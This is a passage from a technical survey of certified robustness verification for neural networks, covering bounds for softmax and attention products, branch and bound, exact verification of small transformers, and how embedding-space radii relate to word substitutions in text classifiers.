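If all scores but one are fixed, this quantity only rises, only falls, or stays constant as the remaining score increases. Each score can therefore move to one end of its range without raising the result, so the minimum lies at a corner of the score ranges. A weighted average is smallest when words with coefficients below the average get as much weight as possible and those above it get as little as possible. After sorting the n words by coefficient, we therefore need to check only n + 1 of the 2^n corners.

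Suppose three words have coefficients −1, 0 and 2, and the exponential of each score lies between 1 and 3. The four candidates are:

| Exponentials | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.33 |
| 3, 1, 1 | −0.20 |
| 3, 3, 1 | −0.14 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0.33 |

The minimum is −0.20. Bounding each weight separately would give −0.31, because it combines the first word's highest weight with the third word's lowest, and no set of scores produces both.

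This lower bound is the highest that any sound method can compute from the coefficients and score ranges alone. But it is a number, not a function of the embeddings, so it cannot cancel against other parts of the network. It also allows combinations of scores that no input produces. In their tests on complete transformer blocks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi therefore also compute an ordinary CROWN bound and keep the higher of the two.

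Replacing CROWN's softmax relaxation raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% on a two-class digit recogniser that divides each image into 16 patches, at a perturbation of 0.03 per pixel. On small attention blocks, the method matched or beat alpha-CROWN in several settings and took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per trial, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 for alpha-CROWN. It did worse than alpha-CROWN on a block with a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. The tests all used images or synthetic scores, and none used a deep transformer, so the gain on text is unknown.

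### Shared noise symbols in DeepT

DeepT, the verifier in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), changes how uncertainty is represented as it passes through the network, using zonotopes as Cert-RNN does. A zonotope's noise symbols are shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. According to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), Girard introduced zonotopes in 2005 for hybrid systems, which mix discrete and continuous behaviour, and Gehr and colleagues first applied them to neural networks in 2018.

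For the word "good" with an l-infinity radius ε, the two coordinates are 1 + ε e1 and 1 + ε e2. Linear layers act on these expressions exactly, so z2 = x1 − x2 becomes ε e1 − ε e2. ReLU(z2) lies between the parallel lines 0.5·z2 and 0.5·z2 + ε, and a new symbol, e3, stands for the position between them:

ReLU(z2) = 0.5·z2 + 0.5ε + 0.5ε e3.

Substituting this into the margin and taking the worst value of every symbol gives 1.5 − 3ε, the same bound as CROWN's. The calculation runs forwards and keeps track of the shared dependence between any two neurons that depend on e3.

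Products create new symbols too. In the running example, x = 2 + e1 and y = 0.5 + 1.5 e2, so

xy = 1 + 0.5 e1 + 3 e2 + 1.5 e1 e2.

The last term is not linear because it contains the product e1 e2. The simplest solution is to replace this product with a new symbol, which gives the lower bound 0.5x + 2y − 2.5, the halfway plane from the table of products. If both factors contain the same symbol, a zonotope can give a tighter bound, because e1² is never negative.

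In a classical zonotope, each noise symbol varies independently, which suits l-infinity balls. DeepT's multi-norm zonotopes add symbols whose joint l1 or l2 norm is bounded, so they can represent l1 or l2 balls directly.

In the earlier example of a 20-word text, one attention head computes about 51,000 products, and each can add a symbol. Merging new symbols that appear in only one sum loses no precision and leaves at most 1,680 new symbols per head. To reduce the number further, DeepT has to merge symbols that several values share. This saves time but loses precision, because the shared uncertainty no longer cancels.

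DeepT also enforces the constraint that attention weights sum to one, which the 2020 verifier does not enforce. Suppose the weights of two words are 0.7 + 0.1 e1 and 0.3 + 0.1 e2, and their values are 5 and 4. The output is 4.7 + 0.5 e1 + 0.4 e2, so it can vary by 0.9 in either direction. But the weights sum to one only if e2 = −e1, which reduces the variation to 0.1. The constraint helps most when the values are similar, and with values of 2 and −1 it would not reduce the variation.

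DeepT's paper reports a 28-fold gain in average radius, but later accounts disagree about how to interpret it. Huang and colleagues write that DeepT is faster than the 2020 verifier based on backward propagation but does not certify more. In the GaLileo paper, Zhang and colleagues call DeepT more precise than the 2020 verifier but slower. The two groups may mean different versions of that verifier, since the GaLileo paper names the faster version, which combines forward and backward propagation. Very large ratios also arise easily in deep networks, where the older verifier's radius may be close to zero.

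### Comparing the gains

Few experiments compare these methods on the same tasks. In one small test, Liu and colleagues fixed the radius on a three-layer SST model and measured how much each method raised the lower bound on the margin, on average, relative to the 2020 verifier. Wei and colleagues' logarithmic softmax bounds raised it by 1.18%, o-BuFFeT by 0.46% and the two together by 1.61%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, as we would expect from methods that tighten different operations. All three gains are small, which suggests that neither relaxation alone accounts for most of the looseness on a three-layer network.

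Certified radii from different papers are not directly comparable, because each group trained its own networks and chose its own texts. For three-layer Yelp models, the 2020 verifier's average l2 radius was 0.072 in Shi and colleagues' experiments and 0.130 in Huang and colleagues'. That difference is far larger than the 8.8% gain from better planes.

Each result in the table below can be compared only with the baseline in its own row, except that the two BuFFeT rows share the same models and tasks.

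| Method | Models | Perturbation | Result against baseline | Time against baseline | Obstacle to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r-BuFFeT | 10 text models, up to 6 layers | one word, l1 | radius up to 1.8 times the 2020 verifier's | 12.6 s against 11.4 s per radius (6-layer SST) | best case, not average |
| o-BuFFeT | same 10 models | one word, l1 | radius up to 3.6 times the 2020 verifier's | 974 s against 11.4 s per radius (6-layer SST) | best case, not average |
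| Interpolated planes | 6 text models, up to 3 layers | one word, l2 | average radius 0.5% to 8.8% above the 2020 verifier's | up to 100 s against 21 s per check (3 layers) | time is for one fixed radius |
| Convex softmax bounds | 1 text model (SST-2) | l-infinity, 0.1 | 47.2% of texts certified, against 45.0% with linear bounds | – | share of texts, not radius |
| GaLileo | text models (SST and Yelp) | lp balls | radius up to 3.24 times the 2020 verifier's | similar | published formula not always sound |
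| Vertex-Softmax | 16-patch digit recogniser | pixels, 0.03 | 77.8% of images certified, against 20.3% with CROWN | – | images, not text |
| DeepT | transformers | l1 and l2 balls | average radius 28 times the best earlier verifier's | – | later papers dispute the advantage |

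## Why the certified radius falls short of the true one

In the two-neuron classifier for "good", the chord that bounds the one unstable ReLU from above limits the certified radius to 0.5, although the prediction is safe up to 0.75. Every verifier that relaxes one neuron at a time in this way has a similar limit.

### The convex relaxation barrier

If a verifier keeps both lower lines of an unstable ReLU, 0 and z, they form a triangle with the chord. This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph over its input range. A linear programming solver can use the triangles of all the neurons at once to find the lowest margin they allow.

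*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that this linear programme limits how tight the bounds from a family of verifiers can be. Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's dual method all enclose each activation separately in a convex region. None of them can give a tighter bound than the programme with the smallest regions and the tightest neuron ranges, whatever lines they use. The result also covers tanh and sigmoid, whose smallest regions have partly curved edges.

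In the example, even the full linear programme certifies a radius of only 0.5, because the margin is lowest when the unstable neuron's output is highest, and the extra lower line does not limit that output from above.

To measure how much the limit matters in practice, Salman and colleagues solved the best linear programme for several image classifiers. They had to solve separate linear programmes to find the range of each hidden neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The true error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either unchanged or after some perturbation within ε. The last two columns give the proven upper bounds on this share obtained with each method.

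| Training | ε | True error | Best linear programme | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.2% to 13.5% | 26.4% | 35.1% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To tighten linear bounds | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The true error is given as a range in the first two rows because the exact solver ran out of time on some images. In the first row, the best linear programme removes between 35% and 40% of the fast method's excess, so most of the excess comes from the barrier. In the last row, there is little excess to remove because training had already made the bounds tight.

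On ten MNIST images, attacks succeeded at distances 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for networks trained normally or on attacked images. For networks trained to tighten the bounds, the distances were less than 1.5 times the certified radius.

The barrier applies only to relaxations that treat a ReLU as a function of its own input, z. A verifier can do better by using the numbers that make up z. In the example, z2 is x1 − x2, and x2 is never below 1 − ε, so

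ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 − (1 − ε).

The right-hand side is a plane in x1 and x2 that no line in z2 can reproduce. Substituting it gives

margin ≥ x2 + 0.5 − ε ≥ 1.5 − 2ε,

which recovers the true radius of 0.75. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops tighter relaxations of single neurons, and reports that a fast algorithm based on them outperforms the strongest algorithm that the barrier allows.

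### Splitting a neuron in two

Splitting the unstable neuron at zero also recovers a radius of 0.75. The margin is 2·x2 − 0.5 where z2 is at least zero, because the ReLU passes z2 through, and x1 + x2 − 0.5 where z2 is at most zero, because the ReLU outputs zero. These two cases cover every point of the ball, and in both the margin is at least 1.5 − 2ε, which is positive for ε below 0.75.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier first computes ordinary linear bounds. If they do not prove the margin positive, it splits one neuron's range and bounds the two parts separately. It discards any part in which the margin is proven positive and splits the others again, until no part remains or time runs out.

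The verifier can also use the constraint that defines each part. Suppose that z runs from −1 to 1, the margin is at least 0.5z + 0.2, and the verifier is working on the part where z ≥ 0. Over the full range, the lowest value of this bound is −0.3, at z = −1, which lies outside the part. Since 0.5z cannot be negative here, subtracting it leaves a valid bound of 0.2. In a large network, the verifier searches for the multiple of z to subtract that gives the best bound.

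For ReLU networks the method is complete, because it can split every unstable neuron if necessary. But each additional neuron it splits can double the number of parts, so the running time can grow exponentially. With tight bounds, the verifier can discard most parts early instead of splitting them further.

How precisely a network's true error can be determined depends heavily on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues ran an exact solver, which handles ReLUs by mixed-integer programming, for up to an hour per image. For an ordinarily trained network with only 200 hidden neurons, at ε = 0.05, the solver could only narrow the true error to between 53% and 94%. For networks of the same size trained to tighten linear bounds, it finished on every image.

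### Splitting gates and products

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a verifier that extends branch and bound to the smooth functions and products in recurrent networks and transformers. In the earlier example of xy, with x between 1 and 3 and y between −1 and 2, the best lower plane has an average gap of 1.5. Splitting x at 2 reduces the average gap to 0.75 in each half, and also splitting y at its midpoint reduces it to 0.375 in each of the four parts. The gap never reaches zero, so the search can end only when the bounds are tight enough.

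For a ReLU, zero is the obvious place to split. For other functions, GenBaB picks the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides. It computes these points in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores them in a table. This takes about 12 to 13 minutes for an LSTM or a vision transformer and is done once per model.

The verifier also needs a rule for choosing which neuron to split. Recomputing the full bound for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB updates only the relaxations that directly follow the candidate, then uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to get directly to the input. One split can tighten several relaxations. An LSTM's cell state, for example, enters both a tanh and the next step's forget-gate product, so narrowing its range tightens both.

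On a four-layer network with sine activations, optimised linear bounds certified 4 of 100 images. Simple branching raised the number to 9, the new way of choosing neurons raised it to 56, and the stored split points raised it to 60.

Gains were uneven on LSTMs and on vision transformers, which process patches of an image much as a text transformer processes words. The table gives the number of images certified within the limit of five minutes per image.

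| Network | Specialised verifier | Optimised linear bounds | GenBaB | No attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 7 steps, 32 units | 63 (PROVER) | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 64 units | 3 (PROVER) | 9 | 14 | 100 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 (DeepT) | 1 | 49 | 67 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 (DeepT) | 7 | 56 | 69 |

For the last three networks, Shi, Jin and colleagues excluded the images that plain CROWN could certify, so the specialised verifiers' low counts cover only hard cases.

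Almost all of the transformers' improvement came from splitting the ReLUs in their feed-forward layers. Splitting only those ReLUs certified 47 images for the smaller transformer and 55 for the larger. Splitting the products and other operations as well added two images for the smaller and one for the larger. The LSTMs, which contain no ReLUs, gained between two and five images each. Branching therefore recovers much of the loss in feed-forward layers but little of the loss from products, at least within five minutes. These tests used no text classifiers.

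### An exact answer for a small transformer

Replacing softmax with sparsemax, which is piecewise linear, makes a transformer easier to verify exactly. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing the number so that the weights add up to 1. For example, scores of 0.6 and 0 give weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 1 and 0, where softmax would give 0.73 and 0.27.

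*Are Transformers More Robust?*, by Liao, Cheng and colleagues, translates such a network into a mixed-integer programme. Binary variables record the order of the scores and which weights are positive, and quadratic constraints represent the products of queries and keys. A commercial solver then searches for the nearest input that changes the prediction. If the solver finishes, the distance to that input is the true safe radius, up to numerical tolerance.

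The test network was small, with one layer, two attention heads and about 1,600 neurons. It predicted whether a car was about to leave its lane, using ten time steps of 14 measurements each. Its accuracy was 98.3% with sparsemax and 98.0% with softmax. Both versions used the simplified layer normalisation, without the division.

Although only the last time step could change, the programme had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. On five inputs, at a radius of 0.05, the solver took 2,367 seconds on average and did not settle every case within its one-hour limit. Two improvements together reduced the average to 223 seconds, the longest run to 644 seconds, and the average number of subproblems from 9.3 million to about 500,000. One computes tighter ranges for the attention weights. The other searches outwards from the original input in thin shells, so it finds nearby failures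 early.

Exact verification rules out loose bounds as an explanation for differences between architectures. Liao and colleagues used it to test five transformers and five feed-forward networks of similar size on 20 inputs per network. At a radius of 0.01, all 100 feed-forward cases were safe, but only 69 of the 100 transformer cases were. Liao and colleagues did not run a linear-bound verifier on the same inputs, so their results do not measure how far its certified radii would fall short of the exact ones.

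### The product of query and key

Sparsemax removes the curvature of softmax but leaves the query-key products in the attention scores. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, by Masoud Ataei, argues that these products make a single attention head difficult to verify. If we know only a range for each score and the value vectors are fixed, we can easily find the worst attention weights by sorting, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also showed. The problem becomes hard when a query and a key can both vary, because the score then depends on the product of two changing vectors.

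Ataei proves that finding a head's worst-case output is NP-hard even for two words whose embeddings each range over a box. The proof uses max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. At a corner of a box, every coordinate is at one of its two ends, and these choices represent a division of the nodes. The score is highest at the corners that represent the best division.

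Approximation is hard too. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always come within 1/200 of the head's output range when the score between the two words varies over an interval whose width is between 1.12 and 2. This result concerns worst-case heads, and trained ones may be easier. The proof also depends on the corners of boxes, so it does not cover l2 balls. The l2 problem is easy with two words, fixed values and balls centred at zero, but Ataei leaves the general case open.

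If the query is fixed, the exact worst case can be computed efficiently. Let h_j be word j's value in the direction that matters for the margin. The head's output exceeds a number λ exactly when

exp(s_1)(h_1 − λ) + … + exp(s_n)(h_n − λ) > 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one word, so the verifier can maximise each term separately and add the results. In the earlier two-word example, the scores are 1 and 0, the values are 2 and −1, and the output is 1.19. Suppose the first word can also take a form with score 0 and value 3. For a threshold of 1.2, the second word's term is −2.2, and the first word's term is 2.17 in its original form and 1.8 in the new one. The highest total is −0.03, which is negative, so the output cannot exceed 1.2.

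Repeating this check for different values of λ locates the worst case to any precision. The same method works when each word moves in a box or an l2 ball, but finding the best form of each word then takes more calculation. The method took a median of 0.13 seconds for heads of GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads each.

In a text classifier, this helps mainly in the first layer, where only the perturbed words have queries that vary.

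### Separate maxima

Linear bounds also lose precision because they bound each operation separately, even when no input can make all the operations reach their worst values together. For example, the sum x1² + x2² has a maximum of ρ² on a disc of radius ρ around zero, where one square can reach ρ² only if the other is zero. A linear-bound verifier bounds each square separately between −ρ and ρ. Any line that lies above the square at both ends has a height of at least ρ² in the middle, so the two upper bounds add up to at least 2ρ² there, whatever their slopes.

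Over a ball centred at the origin, bounding x1² + … + xd² by adding the maximum of each term gives a bound d times too large, because the terms cannot all reach their maxima at the same point. Ataei shows that the variance inside layer normalisation has almost exactly this form. For the 768-number vectors of GPT-2 small, bounding the variance one coordinate at a time overestimates its second-order term by a factor of 767. The overestimate depends on the shape of the perturbation set. On a square, x1² and x2² reach their maxima together at a corner, so adding the two maxima gives the exact maximum of their sum.

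The same reasoning limits the bounding planes for products. In the running example, the product is 1 at the centre of the rectangle, (2, 0.5). A valid lower plane is at most 2 at the corner (1, 2) and at most −3 at the opposite corner (3, −1), so it is at most −0.5 at the centre. Every valid lower plane, including BuFFeT's and the interpolated planes, therefore leaves a gap of at least 1.5 there.

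For small perturbations, most of a network's response is linear, and linear bounds can follow that part closely. The losses described here affect the nonlinear remainder. Ataei isolated this remainder in blocks of GPT-2 small, each with attention and a feed-forward part, and used the theory to predict how loose CROWN's bounds on the remainder would be. The median predicted looseness over 132 cases was a factor of 140. At the two smaller radii tested, CROWN's actual bounds were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large as the predicted sums of separate maxima.

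### A joint bound on GPT-2's attention heads

Ataei's alternative bounds a whole attention head at once. It collects the products of word changes and attention weights in one matrix and requires this matrix to be positive semidefinite, which holds for any real input. The condition links each word's attention weight to its value, so the bound no longer takes the worst case of each independently. This gives a conic programme, a generalisation of a linear programme that standard solvers can handle. Ataei proves that the bound's error shrinks with the square of the perturbation radius.

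The comparison with linear bounds covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on five short prompts. Each test perturbed the normalised input vectors of a single head and bounded that head's output. The comparison therefore gives no certified radius for a whole classifier, which would also have to account for the embeddings, the normalisation and the other heads and layers.

The table shows how far each bound exceeded the worst case, as a median share of the distance the perturbation could move the output. The worst case is exact for a fixed query, but for a varying query it is the worst input that a search found.

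| Query | Perturbation, relative to vector length | CROWN | alpha-CROWN | Conic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% |
| Varying | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Varying | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

The conic bound was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Its advantage increased with the size of the perturbation and was larger when the query could vary. Running alpha-CROWN for 500 steps instead of 20 made almost no difference, as expected from the argument about slopes.

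In these tests, CROWN's error shrank faster with the radius than its theory guarantees. Halving the radius cut the error by a factor of about four with a fixed query and about five with a varying one. CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case. With a varying query, the conic bound took a median of 22 seconds with five input tokens to the head and 382 seconds with 13.

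## What an embedding radius says about changes of wording

Even an exact safe radius ε would not show which changes of wording are safe. The proof does not establish that similar words lie within ε, so we cannot conclude from it alone that no similar word changes the class. It also does not establish that the words within ε are similar, so we cannot assume that a large radius is desirable.

### Which words lie in the ball

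An embedding represents a vocabulary as a finite set of points in a continuous space. One of the embeddings La Malfa and colleagues used is a version of GloVe, which derives vectors from counts of which words occur together, and it places 400,003 words in 50 dimensions. A ball of any positive radius around a word's vector contains infinitely many vectors, almost none of which belong to a word. If the radius is smaller than the distance to the nearest other word, the certificate covers no change of wording.

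La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, distinguish continuous robustness, where every vector in the ball gets the same class, from discrete robustness, where every real word in the ball does. Continuous robustness implies discrete robustness, but not the reverse. If we delete "bad" from the four-word vocabulary of the two-neuron classifier, no replacement for "good" can change the class, but the maximal safe radius is still 0.75. A small region of vectors that match no word can therefore limit the radius in every direction, including those where harmless words lie.

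Antonyms cause a different problem because GloVe gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, such as "good" and "bad" in "the movie was …". Suppose these two vectors are 0.3 apart and a classifier labels both versions of the review correctly. Its maximal safe radius at "good" must then be less than 0.3, however well it handles synonyms. A certificate for a radius of 0.4 would prove that the classifier mislabels one of the two reviews.

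With such an embedding, training for a larger radius can lower accuracy. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska found that fully connected networks trained with IBP on SST-2 lost test accuracy as the training radius grew. Nearby antonyms may be one reason, though robust training often lowers accuracy on images too.

### The radius depends on the units

Multiplying every embedding by s and dividing the first layer's weights by s leaves the network's scores for every text unchanged, since (W/s)(sx) = Wx. But it multiplies all distances in the embedding space by s, including the certified radius and the maximal safe radius. With s = 10, for example, the embedding of "good" changes from (1, 1) to (10, 10), the first-layer weights change from 1 and −1 to 0.1 and −0.1, and the certified radius increases from 0.5 to 5.

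Real embeddings can differ in scale by a factor of about 16. La Malfa and colleagues compared GloVe with embeddings that the Keras library trains together with the classifier. In 50 dimensions, the diameter (the l2 distance between the two words farthest apart) was 0.664 for Keras and 10.918 for GloVe. A radius of 0.5 would cover three quarters of the Keras diameter but less than a twentieth of the GloVe diameter.

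To make radii comparable, La Malfa and colleagues rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1 over the vocabulary, then divide the radius by the diameter of the rescaled space. In l2 with d coordinates, they take the diameter to be √d, the length of the unit cube's diagonal. This is an upper bound on the distance between any two words, and the largest actual distance may be smaller. With 50 coordinates the diameter is 7.07, so a radius of 0.39 becomes a normalised radius of 0.055.

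La Malfa and colleagues' certificates against every possible replacement correspond to a normalised radius above 1. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a word at the centre of the cube is only half a diagonal from the corners, so a normalised radius of 0.5 would already cover the vocabulary. Below 0.5, what the radius means again depends on where the words lie.

Dividing by the diameter corrects for the overall scale, but not for stretching in one direction. In the example, multiply only the first coordinate by 4 and divide its weights by 4. The classifier again behaves as before. "Good" moves to (4, 1) and "fine" to (2.8, 1.2), so their l-infinity distance rises from 0.3 to 1.2. Repeating the linear-bound calculation gives

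margin ≥ 1.5 − 2.25ε,

and a certified radius of 0.67. The original certificate covered "fine", but the new one does not. Even the maximal safe radius, still 0.75, is too small to reach it. As a share of the largest distance between any two of the four words, the certified radius falls from 0.50 to 0.21.

Rescaling every coordinate to the same range fixes the scale of each one, but the choice is arbitrary. A single rare word with an extreme value in one coordinate would compress all the other words into a small part of that coordinate's range.

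### Certified radii and word searches

La Malfa and colleagues measured normalised radii on more than 20 networks. They trained three-layer convolutional networks and LSTMs with 256 hidden neurons on two sets of film reviews (IMDB and SST) and two sets of news items (AG News, with four topics, and NEWS, with seven). They computed the lower bounds with CNN-Cert for the convolutional networks and with POPQORN for the LSTMs.

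The upper bounds came from Monte Carlo tree search, which tries replacement words and concentrates on the positions where replacements have reduced the network's confidence most. Each word could be replaced with one of its 1,000 or 10,000 nearest neighbours.

The certified radius shrank sharply as the embedding grew. The table shows average l2 radii for one-word changes on SST, with Keras embeddings and CNN-Cert.

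| Dimensions | Test accuracy | Certified radius | Diameter | Normalised radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.0% | 0.623 | 2.24 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 75.6% | 0.449 | 3.16 | 0.141 |
| 25 | 75.7% | 0.116 | 5.00 | 0.023 |
| 50 | 81.1% | 0.029 | 7.07 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 81.8% | 0.023 | 10.00 | 0.002 |

The normalised radius falls by a factor of about 140, because the radius itself falls by a factor of 27 and the diameter grows by a factor of 4.5. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that networks with more input dimensions are more vulnerable in general. They see the same trend in their word searches, but that evidence is mixed. On NEWS, going from 50 to 100 GloVe dimensions reduced the share of words with a class-changing replacement from 34.0% to 29.1%. Part of the fall in the certified radius may therefore come from looser bounds or from directions in which no word lies.

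The next table compares the two bounds for 50-dimensional embeddings, with all distances given as fractions of the diameter. The last column averages only over words for which the search found a replacement that changes the class.

| Dataset and embedding | Certified radius | Words with a class-changing replacement | Reported upper bound | Distance where the search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
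| IMDB, Keras | 0.055 | 1.4% | 0.986 | 0.058 |
| SST, Keras | 0.004 | 19.9% | 0.813 | 0.063 |
| SST, GloVe | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.646 | 0.054 |
| AG News, Keras | 0.002 | 15.6% | 0.852 | 0.056 |
| NEWS, GloVe | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.679 | 0.057 |

On IMDB, the reported upper bound of 0.986 mostly reflects how often the search failed. La Malfa and colleagues scored every failed search as the full diameter, and the search failed for 98.6% of words. Those failures contribute 0.986 to the average, and the successful searches add less than 0.001. For the words where the search failed, the diameter isn't a real upper bound, because nobody has found a point within it where the class changes. The factor of 18 between the reported upper bound and the lower bound of 0.055 is therefore not a reliable measure of the gap.

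Where the search succeeded on IMDB, the replacement was at an average distance of 0.058, close to the average certified radius of 0.055. The two averages cover different words, so their closeness doesn't show that the certificate is nearly exact. The certified radii of the vulnerable 1.4% could be much smaller than 0.055. In the other rows, the average distance to a successful replacement is 8 to 57 times the average certified radius.

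Longer texts had larger radii, which La Malfa and colleagues attribute to the number of words that contribute to the decision. A film review usually contains several words of praise or criticism, while the classification of a headline may depend on one word. In LSTMs, words at the start of a text had smaller certified radii than later words, but convolutional networks showed no such pattern. La Malfa and colleagues explain the LSTM pattern by the influence of early words on all later steps, though POPQORN's looser bounds for early words could also contribute.

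The search counts every change of class, including changes that a reader would want. Distance in embedding space doesn't distinguish these from mistakes. In one positive IMDB review, replacing "many" with "worst" made the prediction negative, and a reader might well agree. In the SST review "this is art paying homage to art", replacing "art" with "graffiti" also made the prediction negative, which looks like a mistake.

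La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the radius is more informative for embeddings trained with the classifier. Keras embeddings group words by their effect on the prediction, so distance reflects sentiment fairly well. They argue that a single distance loses too much of what high-dimensional GloVe vectors encode about a word.

### Moving synonyms closer

Another option is to change the embedding so that distance follows meaning more closely. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) start from trained vectors and lists of synonyms and antonyms. Counter-fitting pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, while a third term in its objective preserves the original distances between neighbouring words. It takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, a growing ball around "good" should reach "nice" before "bad".

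*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) points out that counter-fitting moves the two words of a pair regardless of how they relate to all the other words. Pulling a word towards its synonym could therefore also bring it closer to unrelated words.

La Malfa and colleagues measured the effect on AG News. These are average l-infinity radii for one-word changes.

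| Embedding | Original | Counter-fitted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, 5 dimensions | 0.072 | 0.145 | 41.4% | 46.4% |
| Keras, 10 dimensions | 0.026 | 0.088 | 49.1% | 50.5% |
| Keras, 100 dimensions | 0.011 | 0.015 | 77.9% | 80.7% |
| GloVe, 50 dimensions | 0.040 | 0.043 | 89.2% | 87.9% |
| GloVeTwitter, 50 dimensions | 0.050 | 0.033 | 87.7% | 86.6% |

The largest gains occurred in the weakest classifiers, which misclassified about half the headlines. The gain was small for GloVe, and the radius shrank for GloVeTwitter, a version trained on tweets. The results also varied widely between texts. The standard deviation for the five-dimensional embedding after counter-fitting was 0.147, slightly more than the average.

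Counter-fitting changes the distances between words as well as the certified radius, so a larger radius isn't the main benefit to look for. If counter-fitting brings synonyms closer, a ball of the same size covers more of them. Counting the synonyms and antonyms inside each certified ball, before and after, would measure the benefit more directly.

### When the number of words changes

An embedding ball fixes the number of positions, so a certificate can cover only one-for-one replacements, such as "the film was nice" for "the movie was good". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that it cannot cover "an enjoyable thriller", although that phrase expresses much the same opinion.

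Inserting a single word can move several vectors a long way. When "the movie was good" becomes "the movie was not good", the fourth vector changes from "good" to "not" and the fifth from padding to "good", so a ball that covers this insertion must let both positions move that far. An insertion at the start shifts every word and changes the vector at almost every position. A convolutional network with max-pooling over the whole text would still compute nearly the same features, because most phrases remain intact. Comparing texts position by position can therefore give a large distance for a change that hardly affects the network. Deletions cause the same problem by shifting words the other way. Edit-distance certificates avoid this problem by counting insertions and deletions directly.

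Subword tokens make word replacements harder to describe. BERT and many later models split rare words into pieces and give each piece its own embedding. Replacing a one-piece word with a two-piece word lengthens the sequence, as an insertion does, and a spelling mistake can split a familiar word into several pieces. Even if the number of pieces stays the same, a replacement may change two or three at once, so a certificate for one position doesn't cover it. A ball around a fragment such as "un" also has no obvious meaning, since its neighbours may be other fragments that form no word in that position.

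A guarantee that holds when one vector moves by at most ε covers only some replacements of one token by another. It is much narrower than a guarantee for any one-word change, which would also have to cover typing errors, dropped words and an added "not".

### Testing linguistic rules

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska propose replacing distance with linguistic rules, such as negation. A rule turns a text into a set of new texts whose correct labels are known. A classifier with performance p on the ordinary task is semantically robust to the rule if its average performance on the new texts is at least p − τ, where τ is a small tolerance. A rule may change the correct label, whereas robustness within a ball requires the classifier's answer to stay the same. For example, negating "the movie was good" makes the review negative, so the classifier should change its answer.

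They trained 20 networks of each of four types on SST-2: fully connected, convolutional, LSTM and self-attention. All four types reached about 90% accuracy on the ordinary test set. On sentences generated from templates with simple negation, such as "This horror movie is not very boring", they averaged between 40% and 48%, worse than guessing. BERT, which also reached 90% on the ordinary test set, got 79% of the negated sentences right. Adding labelled examples of negation to the training data raised accuracy on these sentences from 48% to 64% for the LSTMs and from 48% to 60% for the self-attention networks, but barely helped the other two types.

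Training with IBP for robustness in embedding space did not consistently improve results. On the template sentences, convolutional networks rose from 38% to 47–50% on negation, but fully connected networks fell from 47% to 28–29% on sentences that mix praise and criticism.

The radii in this experiment were small, however. The larger was 0.01 per coordinate, or at most 0.07 in l2 for a 50-dimensional embedding, while the diameter of the embedding was about 3.17. Few replacement words are likely to lie within this radius of the original word, so the experiment cannot show what training on larger or better-chosen regions would do.

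Semantic robustness is closer to what users mean by robustness, but it provides no proof. It is an average over generated examples, so a classifier that meets the threshold can still fail on a new sentence. The result also depends on the templates, which cover only a few ways of negating a review.

### Regions around whole sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, keep the proof method but change the region it is applied to. They use a sentence encoder, a trained network that turns a whole sentence into one vector, and verify a small classifier that takes this vector as input. A paraphrase with more or fewer words is then another point in the same space. They use the term "embedding gap" for the mismatch between regions of this space and the sentences those regions are meant to represent.

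Their two classifiers are safety filters. One recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, a question that a chatbot may have a legal duty to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot may need to decline. Each classifier takes 30 numbers as input and has one hidden layer of 128 neurons.

Casadio and colleagues first drew a cube around each sentence, as in ordinary l-infinity verification. They then drew boxes around a sentence and several variants of it, generated automatically by adding typing errors, changing words or rephrasing with a language model. A box can be wide in directions where the variants differ and narrow in the others. They rotated the axes beforehand to make the boxes fit more tightly.

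For each set of regions, they measured how many regions a verifier could prove safe and how many perturbed sentences fell inside at least one region. ERAN is an incomplete verifier based on DeepPoly, and Marabou is a complete one based on Reluplex.

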